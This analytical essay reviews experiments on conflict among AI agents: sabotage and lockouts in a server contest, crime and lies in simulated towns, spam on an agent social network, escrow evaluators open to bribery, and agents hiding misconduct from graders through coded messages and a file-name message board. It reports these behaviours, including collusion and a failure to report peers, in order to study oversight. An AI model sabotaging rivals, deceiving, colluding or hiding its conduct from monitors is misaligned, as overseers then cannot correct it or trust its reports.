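The Rust agent, which had expected to win, privately described its proposal as self-serving but principled, and at one point in its reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". Suppose the Rust program answers requests fastest, the Go program takes the least time to build, and the company's programmers already know TypeScript. Each agent could then win under a different reasonable criterion, so choosing the criterion would decide the contest before anyone ran a test.

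The others had good reason to agree to compete, since an agent with a one-in-three chance of winning a fight loses nothing by accepting the same chance in a less damaging contest. Why they conceded is harder to explain. Once the results were in, the losers had no chance left under the agreement, and agents that cared only about finishing their tasks would have gone back to sabotage, which nothing prevented.

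Anthropic calls the agreement a "self-negotiated commitment device", but it could bind only agents inclined to keep their word. When promises were not enforced in Wyse and colleagues' board game, a Claude model made almost all the payments it had promised, while a Qwen model made very few. The losers may have conceded because Claude models tend to keep promises, and a model from another family might have kept fighting. They may also have decided that more fighting would only harm the company. Anthropic's description does not distinguish between these explanations, and "several" runs are too few to estimate how often losers would concede.

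### What an outside judge could have added

The tournament gave the company one working server, which was probably better for it than four hours of sabotage. But the users who had asked for Go and TypeScript lost their migrations without a chance to argue for their choice. A user might have wanted Go because other programs depended on it, and a performance test would not have measured that.

A judge of conduct could have forbidden the lockouts, but the decision about which language the company should use belonged to whoever had authority over the server. An outsider would probably have helped most by stopping all three agents from deploying and passing the question to that person.

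*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes MPAC, an existing protocol for agents that work for different people but share data or files. Agents must declare what they intend to do before they do it, and the protocol represents any conflict in a standard, machine-readable form. Such a rule would have revealed the three incompatible plans before the first deployment, without requiring a verdict on anyone's behavior, and the agents would have had less reason to suspect malice.

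A judge who intervened after a fight had started would have to decide which agents to believe. Anthropic tested a similar skill. A model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and the model was not warned that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so the model could identify the liar by checking for contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An older model could therefore be a poor judge of agents that accuse each other.

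Splitting the evidence among several judges could also cause mistakes. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. It divided the facts among the agents so that the information they all shared favoured the wrong option. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases, while groups of other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each judge on a panel should therefore see the complete record.

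Anthropic used a judge when it had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for software vulnerabilities. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities while processing 27 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but their instructions limited them to the core of each project. Within those core areas, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

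The arbiter judged the agents' findings rather than their conduct, and the agents had little reason to fight because one agent's discovery rarely prevented another's. Anthropic did not run the group without an arbiter, so it is unclear how much the arbiter contributed. Giving one agent authority is not always enough. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference.

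Some damage involves no attack that a judge could punish. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Limiting how many requests each agent may send would prevent this more directly than a judge could.

### Simulated towns with laws and crime

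*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) studied conflict over weeks instead of hours. Each of its five simulated towns had ten agents, which needed energy to survive and paid for it with credits. The agents could punch each other, steal credits and set buildings on fire, although the rules prohibited all three. They could propose laws at a town hall, and a proposal passed if 70% of them supported it. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth had agents from all four models.

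The table's survival and lawmaking figures come from the paper, and its crime counts from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a shorter report by the developer, Emergence AI. A crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Each town ran for about 15 days unless all its agents died first.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
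| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 15 |

The Claude town had the most new laws, but it had no crime from the start, so its record does not show that the laws prevented crime. In the Gemini town, agents added 12 articles, and crime kept rising until the end. A low crime rate can also be a poor measure of success. The GPT-5-mini agents harmed hardly anyone, but they all died within a week because they did too little to stay alive.

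The instructions partly invited violence. Agents needed "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain it, followed by a reminder that violence was criminal. One agent in each town was called a conflict mediator, but its role was to create conflict, by physical confrontation if necessary. The towns therefore tested how models respond to mixed messages, and are a poor guide to how often agents would attack each other during ordinary work.

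Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report detailed results from only one run of each. They describe the general outcomes as consistent but do not give the range of the numbers. A run with 683 crimes is a single observation of a town, because the crimes were not independent. In the Grok town, for example, one punch led to an immediate punch in return, and threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes. Emergence AI itself says it is not making causal claims about the models.

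The counts are also inconsistent. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper attributes 28 acts of arson to one agent in one part of the text and 56 in another. These discrepancies don't change the broad contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns, but they make small differences hard to trust.

One such difference supports the paper's best-known claim, that agents pick up bad norms from their neighbours. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. One Claude agent committed all three. It threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down the Claude agent's home twice. This looks more like retaliation than a change of norms. The Claude agents in their own town had nobody to retaliate against. A court that stopped Flora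 earlier might have prevented the thefts.

Crime in the mixed town also levelled off late in the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten had died by the end, so there were fewer agents left to commit crimes.

### A town without a court

An agent in these towns could file a complaint at a police station. The paper describes four background agents, which handled proposals, wrote a newspaper, and reviewed blogs and code. None of them was assigned to investigate complaints, so filing one apparently only created a record.

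The agents could punish an offender only by passing a proposal against it. In the mixed town, according to the news outlet SAN, they proposed an "Agent Removal Act" to delete Flora and its partner Mira, another Gemini agent, after a series of arson attacks. The act needed four of five votes. Flora voted against it, so it needed Mira's vote, and Mira voted for its own removal.

The vote required 70% of all agents to agree, which made it a weak way to punish anyone. Two offenders who support each other can block any sanction in a group of six or fewer, and four can do so in a group of ten. Because the accused could also vote, this was peer punishment rather than the decision of a fair judge.

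Akkil and colleagues' analysis also incidentally tested how well a language model could have policed the towns. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions and flag deception, then checked its 81 flags against the records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed only 39 as lies. Of the rest, 14 were false alarms, 17 could not be checked, and 11 came from experiments in which agents had openly planned to spread false claims.

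Some of the classifier's false alarms would lead a judge that relied on it to fine victims for complaining. For example, one agent truthfully reported that another had stolen credits and committed arson, and the classifier flagged the report as a fabrication. Checking the accusation against the log of thefts gave the right answer.

The audit also found lies, which were not included in the crime count. The Claude agents committed no crimes but accounted for 18 of the 39 confirmed lies, typically claiming to have no credits left in order to get some from others. The number of separate incidents was smaller, because one lie sent to five agents counted five times. Still, an operator who punished only violence and theft would have found nothing to punish in that town.

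### Objections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers some evidence of how agents correct each other outside an experiment. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and classified 18.4% of the posts as containing instructions. Replies to these posts were more likely to warn or object than replies to other posts, and few replies in either group were abusive.

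Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating risky behavior, but they classified posts and replies by keyword. A post counted as an instruction if it contained words such as "use" or "should", and a reply counted as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "risky" or "unsafe". These words are more likely to come up in any discussion of what to do, so the difference may partly reflect the topic. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether anyone followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

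Spam gave agents a clearer violation to object to. In February, agents filled Moltbook with short coded messages for trading a token, and on one day these made up 96% of all posts. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, examined communities unrelated to cryptocurrency and found 886 posts discussing the spam, 305 of them complaints. Agents complained in half of the communities that discussed the spam but had not received any, so some agents objected on behalf of others.

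The agents only complained, though Feng and colleagues call this active enforcement of norms. The complaints brought the spammers no penalty, and the dataset contains nearly 600,000 spam posts, roughly 2,000 for each complaint.

Complaints could still work if agents cared about disapproval. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by dividing each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and checking whether the next group was more like the best-scoring posts and less like the worst-scoring ones. It was not, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the scores. They measured the content and wording of posts, so they could have missed an agent stopping a harmful practice. But the result gives little reason to expect that a judge's comments alone would change how such agents behave.

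It is also unclear how many of the objections came from agents acting on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) estimated human involvement from the timing of posts. The software wakes agents at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to analyze, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

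The same study contains the best evidence from Moltbook that an outside authority can stop abuse. Four accounts working together produced 32.1% of all comments before the platform intervened and 0.5% afterward. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and other things changed on the platform at the time. Still, the drop is far larger than any effect researchers have linked to agents' complaints, probably because a platform can limit or remove accounts.

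### Escrow for trades between agents

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post about what happens when one agent pays another for a service and receives nothing. The poster proposed holding the payment in escrow and, if there was a dispute, having neutral arbitrators divide it. The arbitrators would put up their own money as security. The post is not evidence that anyone used such a system.

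More formal versions exist. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, drafted a standard for jobs that agents do for each other on the Ethereum blockchain. A job goes through these steps:

1. The client locks the payment in a program on the blockchain.
2. The provider does the work and submits it.
3. An evaluator approves or rejects the work.
4. The program releases the payment if the evaluator approved.

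Only the evaluator can mark a job as completed. It can be another agent, the client or a program that checks a mathematical proof. Its decision binds both sides because the escrow program already holds the money, which is an advantage over a judge who has to collect a fine. But nobody can overturn a bad decision. According to CryptoSlate, a trade publication, the standard includes no dispute resolution and warns that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject jobs as it likes.

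*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists several ways to corrupt the evaluator. A provider could bribe it, secretly run it, or create many false identities so that one of them is likely to be chosen. Suppose a job pays $1,000 and honest work would cost the provider $600. The provider could submit worthless work instead and offer up to the $600 it saves as a bribe. If half of all false approvals are discovered, the evaluator must stand to lose at least $1,200 when caught to have reason to refuse the largest bribe, which is more than the job pays.

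*ERC-8183* recommends using reputation or security deposits for valuable jobs. In the standard's forum thread, one contributor proposed that three reviewers examine disputed work and that two of them must agree. This would make bribery harder only if the reviewers are independent of each other.

There are few public records of evaluators' decisions. In April 2026, one developer in the *ERC-8183* thread announced that an evaluator was ready for jobs. It would use automatic grades to decide whether to pay at once, hold the money or reject the work. Another developer assigned it a test job. A later *ERC-8183* post describes a system still on a test network and awaiting an external audit. These posts show that the mechanism can run from start to finish. They contain no contested cases, so they cannot show whether evaluators are accurate or whether the threat of rejection makes providers more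 honest.

Other systems divide the power differently. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) covers purchases that buyers can cancel and that sellers fulfil later, such as bookings. An operator (the company XDC AI in the first deployment) releases or returns the money held in escrow, but it relies on the seller's own software to determine whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer can get back. An arbiter can resolve a challenge within a set period, but the arbiter is optional. Without one, the seller supplies the decisive evidence in its own dispute.

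*Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that the Agent Payments Protocol records what a user authorized an agent to buy, but does not itself provide for escrow, refunds or disputes. Such a record could still help a judge determine whether an agent exceeded its instructions.

Escrow suits trades because the parties can give what is at stake to a third party beforehand. Agents fighting over a server have nothing comparable to deposit. The closest equivalent would be to give a third party sole control over what runs on the server.

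### Agents that hide from the judge

Agents might also learn to hide their misbehavior from a judge. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that adding a language model to grade agents' behavior will not solve the problem. If lying or sabotage earns a high reward in training, a grader puts pressure on agents to do it more subtly or to help each other conceal it. They might even develop coded messages that no monitor can read.

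A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that misconduct gains an agent 10 points, hiding it takes 1 point of effort, and the grader deducts 20 points whenever it detects an offence:

| Conduct | Gain after effort | Chance of detection | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open misconduct | 10 | 0.8 | 16 | −6 |
| Hidden misconduct | 9 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Good conduct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

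The grader changes the most rewarded behaviour from open misconduct to hidden misconduct, so training would push agents towards hiding their misconduct. The number of recorded offences would also fall, which would make the grader look successful.

Anderson argues from incentives, not from an experiment that added a grader and observed agents learning to hide. But there is evidence for some of the argument's premises. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. This behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. The agents in the server experiment disguised their attacks because their rivals could retaliate, even though no judge was watching. And when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, they set up a hidden message board using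 file names.

Agents may not report each other. Anderson notes that there is no evidence so far that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the attack, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. The agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so more honest agents may never have seen it. Even so, a judge that relied on complaints would not have learned about the attack from the agents that knew of it.

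The best response to the warning is to make misconduct less rewarding. In the example, hidden misconduct stops being worthwhile once the gain falls from 10 points to 5, even if the grader gets no better at finding it. An operator can often reduce the gain by limiting what agents can do, for instance by not letting any agent lock out the others. Better detection also helps, but the grader would have to catch 45% of hidden offences instead of 20% to have the same effect. Logs that agents cannot alter are more promising for detection than the agents' own accounts.

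A developer can also keep the judge's verdicts out of training. The judge could still stop or fine an agent during its work, but the agent's model would not learn directly from which offences had escaped notice. This reduces the pressure to evade the judge but does not remove it. Anderson warns that agents may come under pressure to evade monitors even when nobody applies it deliberately, and an agent that remembers earlier cases could learn what the judge overlooks.

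Anderson recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation. Model judges also tend to favour their own outputs, which is another reason to use a different model. But a judge from another family can still miss a well-hidden offence, so the operator needs an independent check. People could investigate a random sample of cases in depth, including some that the judge had cleared, and keep the results out of training. If the judge records fewer offences over time but the investigators find as many as before, the agents have probably learned to hide their offences.
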